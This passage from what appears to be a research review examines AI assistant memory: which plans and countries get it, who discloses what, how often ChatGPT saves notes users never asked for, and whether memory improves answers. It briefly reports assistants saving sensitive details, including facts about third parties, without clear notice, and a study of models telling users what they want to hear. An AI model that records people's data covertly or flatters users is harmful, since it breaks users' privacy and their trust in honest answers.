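| ChatGPT | Free, mostly recent chats; more capacity and older chats on Plus and Pro | 1,500 characters free; 5,000 on Plus and Pro | Free with 5 files; 25 or 40 files paid | Some apps on every plan; Gmail and saved files feed memory on Plus and Pro only |
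| Claude | Memory free; search of old chats paid | Free | 5 projects free; unlimited paid | Standard connections and one custom connection free |
| Gemini | Free, if the user lets Google save their activity | Free | Free as "Gems", on the same condition | Gmail and Drive free, on the same condition |
| Grok | Free | Free | None found | Free |
| Perplexity | Free; self-improving version on the Max plan only | Only inside a project, up to 8,000 characters | Yes, but unclear whether free | Gmail, Drive and Dropbox on Pro and Max only |

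Vonk found contradictory information about Claude too. Anthropic's pricing page lists projects on every plan. One of its help pages says free users can have five projects, but further down it says only paying users can give a project its own instructions. Someone who wants Claude to follow the same brief in every chat about a client would create a project mainly for those instructions.

Whether a user has to pay for personalization therefore depends on where the relevant information is. Someone whose plans are mostly in Gmail can connect it to Gemini or Claude for free, but would have to pay to connect it to Perplexity. Someone who has discussed a novel with Claude for a year gets memory for free but has to pay for Claude to search the original conversations, which matters when the summary in memory is too short to include details such as a minor character's name.

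### Restrictions that money does not remove

Some users can't get certain features at any price because of where they live. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in April 2025, it excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Plus subscribers there paid for the plan but didn't get its main new memory feature. LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* reports that OpenAI later completed the release in these countries.

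When free users got their lightweight version that June, ChatGPT switched it on automatically for anyone outside Europe who already used memory. European users first saw a prompt, according to The Decoder. This gave them an explicit choice, but anyone who dismissed the prompt without reading it would have continued to get less personalized answers.

Among later features, Computer History reached Europe one week after its release elsewhere, and dots about two months after. In the autumn of 2026, users could still connect health records and bank accounts only in the United States. A free user in Ohio could ask ChatGPT about their connected blood tests, while a Pro subscriber in Berlin would have had to upload or type in the results.

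An employer's plan can also provide less memory than a free personal account. OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in its Enterprise plan for regulated organizations. Administrators can turn it on, but OpenAI's agreement on handling protected health information does not cover the feature, so staff are not supposed to enter patients' details when they use it.

Gemini's main condition for personalization is that users let Google save their activity. Vonk reports that Gemini's memory, Gems and connection to Gmail work only while saving is on, and that Google also uses the saved activity to train its models. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training, so even free users can keep memory on without letting OpenAI train on their chats.

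## Who uses assistants most, and who reveals most to them?

People differ widely in how much they use an assistant. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan from December 2022 to February 2026. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162 because some people were very heavy users. A quarter of participants had about 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had about 193 or more. The 530 participants (42%) who had at least 30 conversations over at least a year accounted for 78% of all conversations. All the participants were active users who did paid tasks on a crowdsourcing site, so the spread in the general population is probably wider.

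Use can be far more concentrated than this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that in a set of public chat logs, 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all conversations in the logs, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. But public logs exaggerate this concentration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a widely used public collection, and found that WildChat heavily over-represents skilled "power" users.

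People who use an assistant intensively don't always build up a long history with it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a work tool for searching health records. The fifth of users who did the most tasks per active day accounted for 59% of all tasks. Yet half of these users were active on seven days or fewer, and 12% were active on only one.

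### Income, age and country

In the United States, younger and richer households started using ChatGPT sooner. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) analysed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024. The share that had ever opened ChatGPT rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% in late 2024. Stanford's August summary of the research, *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar, 2026), reports a share of 24% where the head of the household was 34 or younger and 11% among older households. Households earning over $100,000 a year, and especially those earning over $200,000, were also much more likely to have used it.

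The gaps by income and age widened over the period. Richer and younger households were also more likely to keep using ChatGPT, so they would tend to have longer histories for its memory to draw on. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time nearly tripled in a year, from 0.14% to 0.40%. The number of households that had tried ChatGPT grew more slowly, so those households must have been using it more on average.

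These figures leave out phones and work computers. If poorer households are more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone, the study overstates the income gap. The data also end before ChatGPT began using past chats, and they don't include education.

Money is only part of the explanation, because some households evidently had more use for ChatGPT than others. Blank and colleagues also measured how much time each household spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on websites whose functions ChatGPT could largely take over, such as sites for homework or job applications. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

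The researchers used the same measure to estimate how adoption affected households. Time on productive websites stayed the same, while time on leisure websites more than quadrupled. They infer that ChatGPT made online chores between 76% and 176% more efficient, which freed time for leisure. This inference depends on a model of how households divide their time, since browsing records don't show how much anyone got done. The effect on leisure is also surprisingly large, and households that did more homework or job hunting in 2021 might have changed their habits by 2024 even without ChatGPT. But if the estimate is roughly right, unequal use already had consequences before most of today's memory features existed.

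Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Anthropic reports that find Claude's use heavily concentrated in high-income countries, and a 2025 OpenAI study that finds ChatGPT use growing fastest in low- and middle-income ones. Many people in low- and middle-income countries will have short histories with assistants for now because they started later.

### Who tells an assistant about their life?

Heavy users of assistants don't always reveal more about themselves. Hicke and Tomlinson found that more active Copilot users did more complex and professional tasks, which may reveal little about their private lives. In the four countries studied by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, by contrast, between 55% and 64% of conversations were personal, and the rest were about work or coursework.

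Researchers have measured health disclosures most closely. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used the same donated histories but left out people who had sent ten messages or fewer. A language model rated each of 179,057 conversations and classified 21% of them as containing personal health information. Much of this was mild, such as someone's age in a question about exercise. About 3.6% of all conversations carried a high privacy risk, for example because they combined a diagnosis with the name of a clinic.

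Women disclosed health information in 27% of their conversations and men in 18%. The share was 33% in Brazil and 18% or 19% in the other three countries. Some of the gap between women and men may come from this difference between countries, because Brazil was the only country where women outnumbered men in the sample. If women wrote 55% of the Brazilian conversations, in line with their share of the Brazilian participants, the country difference would explain about 30% of the gap.

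The rest of the gap may be real, but a few heavy users could have produced much of it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accounted for such users when they compared the topics that women and men discussed. In Nigeria, women appeared to ask more about health and self-care, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Zaman and Hoque suggest that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because of long waits in public health care. This is plausible, but they describe similar shortages in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where people disclosed much less.

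People have also become more open over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified conversations as asking for information, requesting a task or "expressing", which covers sharing emotions, statements and reflections. They compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and increased for 81% of users.

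People who joined at different times changed in parallel, so the cause may be something that affected everyone at once, such as changes in ChatGPT or in what people thought it was for, rather than people opening up as they got used to the assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits. Copilot is a different product with different users, so both results can be correct, but they give little reason to expect that more use alone will make someone more open with an assistant.

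One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that almost all contained a request. A Nigerian user had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. A Brazilian user asked about a passage of scripture while explaining that an illness was making it hard to prepare for a religious role. These people had to describe their situation to get a useful answer. Someone who brings practical problems like these to ChatGPT will therefore reveal more to it than someone who uses it for translation, whether or not they mean to.

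### Who wants to be known?

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, surveyed what people want an assistant to take into account and then tested what assistants do. They ran both studies in April and May 2025 with participants in the United States. The survey had 1,200 respondents, with 300 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each respondent saw 20 random questions from a set of 60 and ticked the ones they would want a personalized answer to.

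Demand for personalized answers depended strongly on the question. About 66% of people wanted one to "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and 63% to a question about discussing their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Only 21% wanted one when asking for a short piece of Python code. People wanted personalization for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones.

For each question they ticked, respondents chose which of their characteristics the assistant should consider. They also rated two worries from 0 to 10: that answers would be too generic, and that answers would stereotype them by race or gender.

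| | Black respondents | White respondents | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to personalize by race | 16.7% | 11.1% | – | – |
| Questions to personalize by gender | – | – | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Black respondents and women worried more about both problems. Wang and colleagues call this a personalization double bind, borrowing from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's account of choices in which every option contributes to a person's own oppression. For example, a Black woman who asks an assistant to suggest a haircut may get a default answer that suits someone else if it ignores her race and gender, or a stereotype if it uses them. A White man can expect the default to suit him fairly well.

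The survey's wording may exaggerate part of this difference. Before rating their worry about generic answers, respondents read that internet users tend to be "more educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or White" and that default answers may target that group. This implies to Black respondents that generic answers are probably meant for someone else. The gap in worry about stereotyping is larger, and the question about it had no such introduction.

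Despite the double bind, Black people and women did not avoid personalization. More than half of every group said they would switch on each of four kinds of personalization, based on their own instructions, past chats, search history or whatever the company knows about them. Wang and colleagues argue that similar choices can hide different levels of worry, and the ratings in their study support this. But the result also makes it less likely that these groups will end up with default answers because they declined personalization.

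In the survey, Black respondents were also more likely to use chatbots frequently (58%, compared with 45% of White respondents). Age may account for much of this difference, since 54% of Black respondents were under 35, compared with 33% of White respondents. In the field study, 40 of the 200 Black ChatGPT users paid for a subscription, as did 41 of the 200 White users. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a site for paid surveys, so these figures don't show how common use is in the wider population.

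The survey also tested whether an assistant's apparent race changes what people want it to know. Some respondents saw a chatbot called Kate with the face of a White woman, others saw Imani with the face of a Black woman, and the rest saw no face. People wanted personalization for 43.5% of questions with Kate and 40.6% with Imani. Black respondents wanted Kate to make more use of their race, and White respondents wanted Imani to. One explanation the researchers offer is that people take the face as a sign of who the product was built for, and want it to adjust to them if it seems built for someone else.

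### What ChatGPT and Gemini recommended

For the field study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users asked their own accounts 13 standard questions and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions matched survey questions, so the researchers could compare what people want with what they get.

Survey respondents wanted a personal answer about dinner more than about any other subject, but ChatGPT gave almost everyone the same suggestions. When asked for five cuisines, it included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one.

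Dating apps were the other subject on which people got less personalization than they wanted. ChatGPT recommended an app designed for queer users to 14 of 77 queer participants. It also recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men. The same model recommended none of the specialized apps when the researchers queried it without a user account, so ChatGPT apparently used some personal information, but often badly.

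On the other five subjects, including films and haircuts, Wang and colleagues found more personalization than people had asked for. They measured personalization as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. Language models often give different answers when the same person repeats a question, and this measure counts that random variation as personalization, so the comparison may overstate how much the assistants adapted to users.

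At the group level, recommendations to Black and White users, and to women and men, mostly differed no more than chance would explain. The main exception was haircuts, which both assistants matched to gender. Gemini also recommended somewhat different credit cards and neighbourhoods to women and men. Differences are far larger in tests that state the user's race or gender in the prompt than they were in these real accounts.

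On these questions, at least, a Black user who switched personalization on ran little risk of the racial stereotyping that the survey respondents feared, but was also unlikely to avoid the generic answer. Dinner suggestions didn't need to draw on race, since a user who had told ChatGPT that she often cooks Ethiopian food would have given it better evidence than a guess based on her background. But someone whose tastes differ from the default has to disclose more to get an equally suitable answer.

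These results come from assistants that had much less information about their users than assistants have now. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 319 were on the free plan, which didn't draw on past chats until June 2025, and 162 had no saved memories. The researchers also had everyone use GPT-4o mini, a small model even then. The same questions might get more varied answers today.

### A memory that most users had not noticed

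When the researchers guided participants to ChatGPT's list of saved memories, 68% said they hadn't known it existed. The figure was 55% among the 238 people whose list contained something, which implies about 87% among those whose list was empty. Gemini personalized from search history at the time, and 67% of its users didn't know that.

The notes included medical histories, illegal drug use, and details about friends and children. One was about the user's plan to try Claude instead. After looking through their own list, 23% of people planned to remove something and another 36% said they might.

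Right after reviewing the list, 91% still said they would use memory. At the end of the study, after seeing the answers to all 13 questions, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. For Gemini, the figures were 92% and 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that experiencing personalization changes people's minds more than information about it does.

The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the two questions differed. The first was "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?" The last was whether people wanted instructions for turning personalization off, and only the answer "No, I prefer to keep personalization on" counted as keeping it. Someone who was merely curious about the instructions was counted as wanting to turn it off. The researchers had also told everyone to switch memory on for the study and promised to explain later how to turn it off, so some people may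 have been returning to their usual setting.

People's privacy choices are also easy to shift toward disclosure. The researchers asked participants to share the contents of their saved memories and offered a random half of them 40 cents. Among people with something to share, 21% did so without the payment and 44% with it. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, likewise found a stark gap between what 300 American ChatGPT users said about privacy and how they behaved. What people choose to reveal is therefore a poor guide to how much they want an assistant to know about them.

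### What ChatGPT stores without being asked

Dash and colleagues found that in 2025 ChatGPT was already writing most memories without a request from the user. Larger counts from 2026 show the same pattern. Zaman and Hoque examined the saved memories of 766 people from the four-country collection, who made up 72% of the people in their study. They found a request to remember something in only 4.6% of cases, with no significant differences between demographic groups. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 separate notes, apparently from the same 766 people, and found that users had requested only 0.6% of them.

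The two estimates differ partly because Zaman and Hoque searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which people also use for other purposes. Garimella relied on a language model's labels in a quick first analysis that he says needs further checking. By both estimates, users asked for fewer than one in twenty of the notes.

ChatGPT had stored an average of 16 notes about each of the 766 people, but 189 of them had only one or two. About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appeared in 15%, jobs, employers and other economic details in 6%, and family details in 4%. Garimella classed 84 notes, belonging to 46 people, as highly sensitive. They included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, and one record of missed mortgage payments.

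Other counts that make memories look more intimate use broader categories. Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the notes they examined, but their category includes any desire or intention, so a plan to learn Spanish could qualify. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of stored memories, nearly twice the rate in conversations. But most of these were details such as age, gender or occupation, and the same rating model classed 82% of the memories as posing no privacy risk. By that stricter standard, health information appeared in about 18% of memories and 21% of conversations. ChatGPT's memory therefore seems to have reflected what people talked about without singling out their health.

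When an assistant stores details automatically, the information it holds about a person depends less on what they chose to disclose. Someone who mentions an illness once to get advice may not know that ChatGPT has kept it. In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque found that the "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something. Deleting the conversation doesn't necessarily delete the saved memory.

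The rebuilt background synthesis weakens the connection further, because it can draw on many chats and combine remarks that nobody thought of as disclosures. All these counts cover the older saved memories, so they don't show how much more the synthesis has added. But it probably makes the subjects people discuss matter more and their willingness to manage a list of notes matter less. An assistant can now learn a lot about a user who never opens the settings but asks for help with a divorce, a diagnosis and a job search over a year.

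Assistants store information about some people who don't use them. Garimella found 703 notes, from more than a quarter of the 766 users, that contained identifying information about someone else. The notes included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. These people don't benefit from the notes, because a ChatGPT account of their own would start with an empty memory.

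## Do the users an assistant knows best get better answers?

Assistants now remember more about their users and use those memories more often, but there is little evidence that this benefits the users they know best. When people compare answers written with and without the assistant's memories of them, they prefer each kind about equally often. In a four-month trial of an AI diary, extra memory did not make users more satisfied. Long-time Claude users have slightly more successful conversations than new users, but skill and self-selection alone could explain the difference.

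An assistant's knowledge of a user helps only if the assistant recalls the right fact, the fact changes the answer, and the user benefits from the change. Even the right fact can make an answer worse, as when a vegetarian is booking dinner for colleagues who would prefer steak and the assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants.

### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory

In June 2026, OpenAI published results from its own tests of three generations of ChatGPT's memory on Plus and Pro accounts: saved memories (2024), saved memories combined with the first background synthesis (2025), and the rebuilt synthesis (2026).

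Some test prompts required a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. Others tested preferences, for example whether a vegetarian who asked for meal-prep ideas got vegetarian ones. A third group tested whether the memory was up to date. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned to California from Singapore asks for takeaway places that are still open. ChatGPT lists places open at 5:19 a.m. in Singapore when its memory is stale, but lists restaurants near the user's home when it has the new memory.

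OpenAI gave the scores only in charts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Arora's *ChatGPT can now remember better* (2026) report them in text, and the two articles agree on the scores they both include.

| Share of test prompts passed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
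| Staying up to date | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, though ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests in 2026. The scores also measure recall and use together, because an answer passed only if it used the relevant information correctly.

OpenAI has not said how many prompts it used, how it chose them or who scored the answers. It also has not said whether all three generations ran on the same language model. If the model also improved between 2024 and 2026, memory explains only part of the improvement in the answers.

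Neither OpenAI nor the two articles give scores for free accounts. Engadget reported that free users had no background synthesis before June 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 figures don't describe the memory those users had until then. OpenAI also didn't compare users with long and short histories, so its results show that ChatGPT's memory improved for subscribers, but not whether the subscribers it knows best get the best answers.

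### From remembering to acting

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and use separately on the same 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 fictional users. For each preference, they wrote three versions of the conversation in which the user reveals it. For example, a user with a pollen allergy might say that they get hay fever every spring. In another version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the third, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, without mentioning an allergy.

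To test recall, the researchers asked the assistant directly whether the user had seasonal allergies. In a separate session, they asked it to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. Another model, GPT-5, compared this answer with the same assistant's answer without memory. The assistant passed if the answer with memory took better account of the allergy.

The researchers tested 16 systems. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which read each user's entire history before answering.

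| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Acted on | Acted on, if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 99.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned it in passing during another task | 56.1% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Implied it while discussing a related subject | 80.9% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

Gemini did far better with preferences that users stated directly. But the test probably understates how much heavy users gain from passing remarks, because each preference came up in only one passage. A real user with hay fever is likely to mention it every spring.

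Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Across systems, this rate was lowest for health preferences and second lowest for emotional ones, even though the systems recalled emotional preferences better than any other kind. Feng and colleagues suggest that health and emotional preferences take more reasoning to apply. A taste for Thai food has clear implications for a restaurant recommendation, but it is harder to see how stress at work should change advice on productivity. Telling an assistant about a serious illness may therefore benefit a user less than mentioning a favourite cuisine.

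Feng and colleagues also looked for the cause of 722 failures in which a system recalled a preference but didn't act on it. The system combined GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, software that extracts short facts from conversations. Adding the original conversation to the prompt fixed 31% of the failures, so in those cases the system had failed to retrieve the right material. Another 53% disappeared only when the researchers stated the preference plainly, as in "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16%, the model didn't follow even the plain statement. Most of the failures therefore happened because the model didn't infer the preference from the history, not because the history was missing, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer of them.

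Some of the passes may be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini without Mem0 passed the action test for 14.4% of the preferences that users had mentioned in passing, but it could recall only 9.1% of them. The study's users were fictional, so they couldn't say whether they liked the answers. An answer passed if it took account of the preference, even if the user would rather it hadn't.

### The same gap in real conversations

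*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) found a similar gap with real users. For four months, 40 paid participants wrote about their lives to "Luke", an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory, and used them as a benchmark for several models.

At one such moment, a user planned to relax by listening to the music Luke had recommended. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind but did not name any of the music. When the researchers asked the same model which artists Luke had recommended, it listed Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians.

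When GPT-4.1-mini had the full history, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about it correctly. But only 22.2% of its ordinary replies showed it remembered the subject, and it mentioned only 7.9% of the individual facts. The last figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a friend who remembered every fact wouldn't normally list them all either.

The researchers compared giving models a short summary of past conversations with giving them progressively larger amounts of the original text. The extra text raised accuracy on direct questions by 32 to 34 percentage points in each of three models, but it hardly affected how often ordinary replies showed memory. The share of replies that did so varied by at most 8.2 points within any model and didn't rise steadily with the amount of text.

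The choice of model made much more difference. With only the summary, GPT-4.1-mini showed memory in 23.6% of its replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.9% and GPT-5.5 in 53.4%. The form of the memory also mattered. Adding Mem0 to GPT-4.1-mini raised its share to 58.3%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Mem0 raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini acted on what it recalled from 16.3% to 54.6%. A few short notes may be easier for a small model to use than months of conversation.

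These results make it less surprising that ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to almost everyone in Wang and colleagues' study of real accounts.

### Do people prefer the personalized answer?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, 87 people judged answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Each participant used a prompt in their own account to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two answers, one with nine relevant pieces of this information and one without them. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to personalize.

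| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it meaningfully improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The average personalization gain was thus close to zero under the first two instructions and apparently negative under the third, but there were strong preferences in both directions. People tended to like the personalized answer when the remembered facts were relevant to the question, and to dislike it when the model assumed too much about them. They also preferred longer answers with more headings, and length and headings predicted their choices better than anything related to memory.

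Participants preferred the answers with memory more than half the time when GPT or Claude wrote them, but much less often when Gemini did. However, no weighted average of the three models' results matches the overall figures for the same instruction. The researchers must have counted different sets of judgments or made an error, so the comparison between models is unreliable.

The way the researchers chose questions limits what we can conclude about everyday use. They excluded questions that depended on an earlier conversation, where memory is likely to help most. A request about "my underwater photography setup" would probably have been left out. From 100 candidate questions per person, they then kept the 15 for which memory changed the answer most, so its effect on a typical self-contained question, good or bad, is likely to be smaller than in the study.

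People's judgments were also unstable. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and made the same choice only 68% of the time. Participants also judged the answers by reading them, without trying the advice. Someone may prefer a generic travel plan when reading it, then regret following it because the hotel is too noisy.

Even so, the results are a reason for caution about automated tests of personalization. On pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalized answer 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a scoring model built to predict human preferences chose it 81% of the time when it could see the person's memories. An automated judge may reward an answer for mentioning the user's job or home town when the user would rather it hadn't. Feng and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this error because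 they asked their judge only whether an answer took account of a preference, not which answer was better.

### Four months with an AI diary

Sumida and colleagues come closest to a randomized trial of memory in real use. They randomly assigned each of the 1,872 diary sessions to one of seven kinds of memory, and the user rated the session from 1 to 7. In the simplest version, Luke got only a summary of past conversations. The others added some or all of the original text, or software that searched it for relevant passages.

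On existing tests of recall, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but satisfaction stayed about the same. The researchers removed people who gave nearly every session the same rating or submitted poor-quality text, which left 1,270 sessions from 29 people. In those sessions, the average rating for every kind of memory was within 0.06 standard deviations of the rating for the summary alone, a difference too small to notice.

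Luke always had the summary, so this is not a comparison of memory with no memory. Adding a detailed history to a decent summary seems to have done little for these users, which fits the general pattern of diminishing returns.

A simpler explanation is that users had little chance to notice the extra history, because GPT-4.1-mini rarely used it. Their satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where Luke picked up on their references to the past. This figure comes from only 48 sessions with 16 people, and the researchers didn't control when Luke succeeded. For example, on a day when a user was cheerful and wrote clearly, Luke may have understood the reference more easily, and the user may have given a higher rating anyway.

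The researchers found 72 moments when users relied on Luke's memory, in at most about 4% of sessions. Even if the 0.56 is entirely due to memory, going from failing at all of these moments to succeeding at all of them would raise average satisfaction across sessions by only about 0.02 standard deviations. With about 180 rated sessions for each kind of memory, the trial could easily have missed a difference ten times as large. Memory may therefore be valuable on the rare occasions when people rely on it and still have no detectable effect on average ratings.

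Those occasions may be more common than the count suggests, because the researchers looked only for explicit signs such as "Do you remember?" or "As I mentioned before". They may also be more common with a work assistant than with a diary, because someone who returns to the same software project every morning needs the assistant to know what happened yesterday more than someone describing a new day does. The participants were also unusual, because 37 of the 40 were women and all were paid.

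### Long-standing users succeed more often

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

Part of this difference comes from what people use Claude for. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while those with the least experienced users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal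 use.

Anthropic favors the explanation that people get better at using Claude with practice. Long-standing users were more likely to work through a task with Claude step by step, and less likely to hand over the whole job in one instruction. A person who has learned to include the relevant figures in a request, and to say what was wrong with the first draft, will get better answers even if the assistant remembers nothing about them. They would keep most of this advantage if they moved to a new account or a competitor's assistant.

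Satisfied users are also more likely to stay, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data left out people who had given up on Claude. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all newcomers write clear requests and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half write vague ones and succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second are still using Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is about 73%. That gap of about 3 points is as large as the one Anthropic found within tasks, though nobody's success rate has changed and memory has played no part.

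People who joined early may also differ from those who joined later. Anthropic found that the language of users' requests required almost one more year of schooling for each year since they had signed up. Claude is unlikely to have taught them that much, so most of this difference probably existed before they joined.

Paying users also get stronger models, so comparisons of experienced and new users could be misleading if experienced users are more likely to subscribe. Anthropic adjusted for the model, which deals with much of this problem. But its list of adjustments doesn't include the user's plan, which can affect personalization in other ways.

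The comparison also can't isolate the effect of memory because Anthropic grouped people by when they signed up. Someone who joined a year ago and has used Claude three times counts as long-standing, and someone who joined in December and has used it all day ever since counts as new. The analysis didn't account for who had memory switched on or what it contained. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so one in which the user politely accepted a bad recipe might count as a success.

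Memory could still explain some of the gap. It could even help by more than 3 to 5 points if experienced users bring harder problems within the same category, which would otherwise lower their success rate. The data are consistent with memory helping, having no effect or doing slight harm.

### The comparison that would isolate memory

A company could measure what memory contributes by randomly hiding it from the model for some requests while keeping the user, model, plan and request the same. Users' experience and the quality of their requests would then be the same on average in both groups, so any difference in results would come from memory. The company could also check whether this difference was larger for heavy users than for occasional ones.

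This design would exaggerate the benefit of memory in one respect. People who rely on memory write shorter requests, so a user who asks about "my setup" would get a poor answer if the company hid the memory without telling them, but would have named the camera if they had known memory was off. To measure how much memory helps people who can adapt, the company would have to assign them to use the assistant with or without it for several months and tell them which version they had. The difference between the two groups would then include the time people saved by not repeating themselves.

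A larger gain for heavy users still wouldn't prove that their longer history caused it, because they may bring tasks where any amount of memory helps more. The company could test this by randomly varying how much of each person's history the model received, as Sumida and colleagues did with their diary. If heavy users did just as well with a tenth of their history, the rest would be adding little.

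Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure of whether answers are better, since people may enjoy answers that flatter them. Better measures would include how often users had to correct the assistant or repeat themselves, and whether the code ran or the part they ordered fitted. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study involving 38 people, in which researchers at MIT and Penn State compared models with and without memory. They measured how far the models told people what they wanted to hear, not whether memory made the answers more useful.

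No known published trial compares memory on and off in everyday use of a major assistant and measures whether users do better. The companies may have run such tests privately. If about 70% of conversations succeed without memory, detecting an improvement of one percentage point would take roughly 33,000 conversations with memory and as many without. OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, could collect that many in well under a day, but few university researchers could.

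## When does being well known make the service worse?

What an assistant knows about a user can make its answers worse. The assistant may use a fact that has nothing to do with the request, agree with a user's mistaken belief, or let the user's background affect an answer that shouldn't depend on it. Researchers have produced all of these failures in tests, often with only one or two stored facts, so they can affect occasional users as well as heavy users. But most of the tests use invented users and questions chosen to trigger the failures, so they show which failures are possible and which models are less prone to them, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

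### Preferences that don't apply

Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how an irrelevant preference reaches the model. The assistant's software searches memory for notes similar in meaning to the request and adds the one about music to the context, whether or not it should affect the answer. The model then has to recognize that the note doesn't apply.

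Their benchmark, RPEval, tests whether models do this. The researchers used language models to write everyday requests and pair them with preferences. For each pair, the correct choice is to ignore the preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. People checked more than 1,000 of the 8,255 pairs, and 953 went into the final test.

When the preference was irrelevant, human judges ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models were instructed to consider whether each preference applied. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B must have strongly tended to use whatever preference they were given.

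In another part of the test, the models write full answers and GPT-4.1 rates how serious their errors are. The researchers settled on five types of error after examining 100 failures on RPEval and 100 bad answers from a commercial assistant. The examples below are mostly invented.

| Error type | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Offers only what matches the preference when general suggestions would also suit | A vegetarian asks what Lisbon is known for and reads only about vegetarian restaurants |
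| Redundant information | Mixes general and preference-based suggestions when the user needs only one kind | A vegan asks for a birthday cake and gets three recipes with butter as well |
| Under-personalization | Ignores a preference that matters | A vegetarian asks for a week of dinners and gets chicken |
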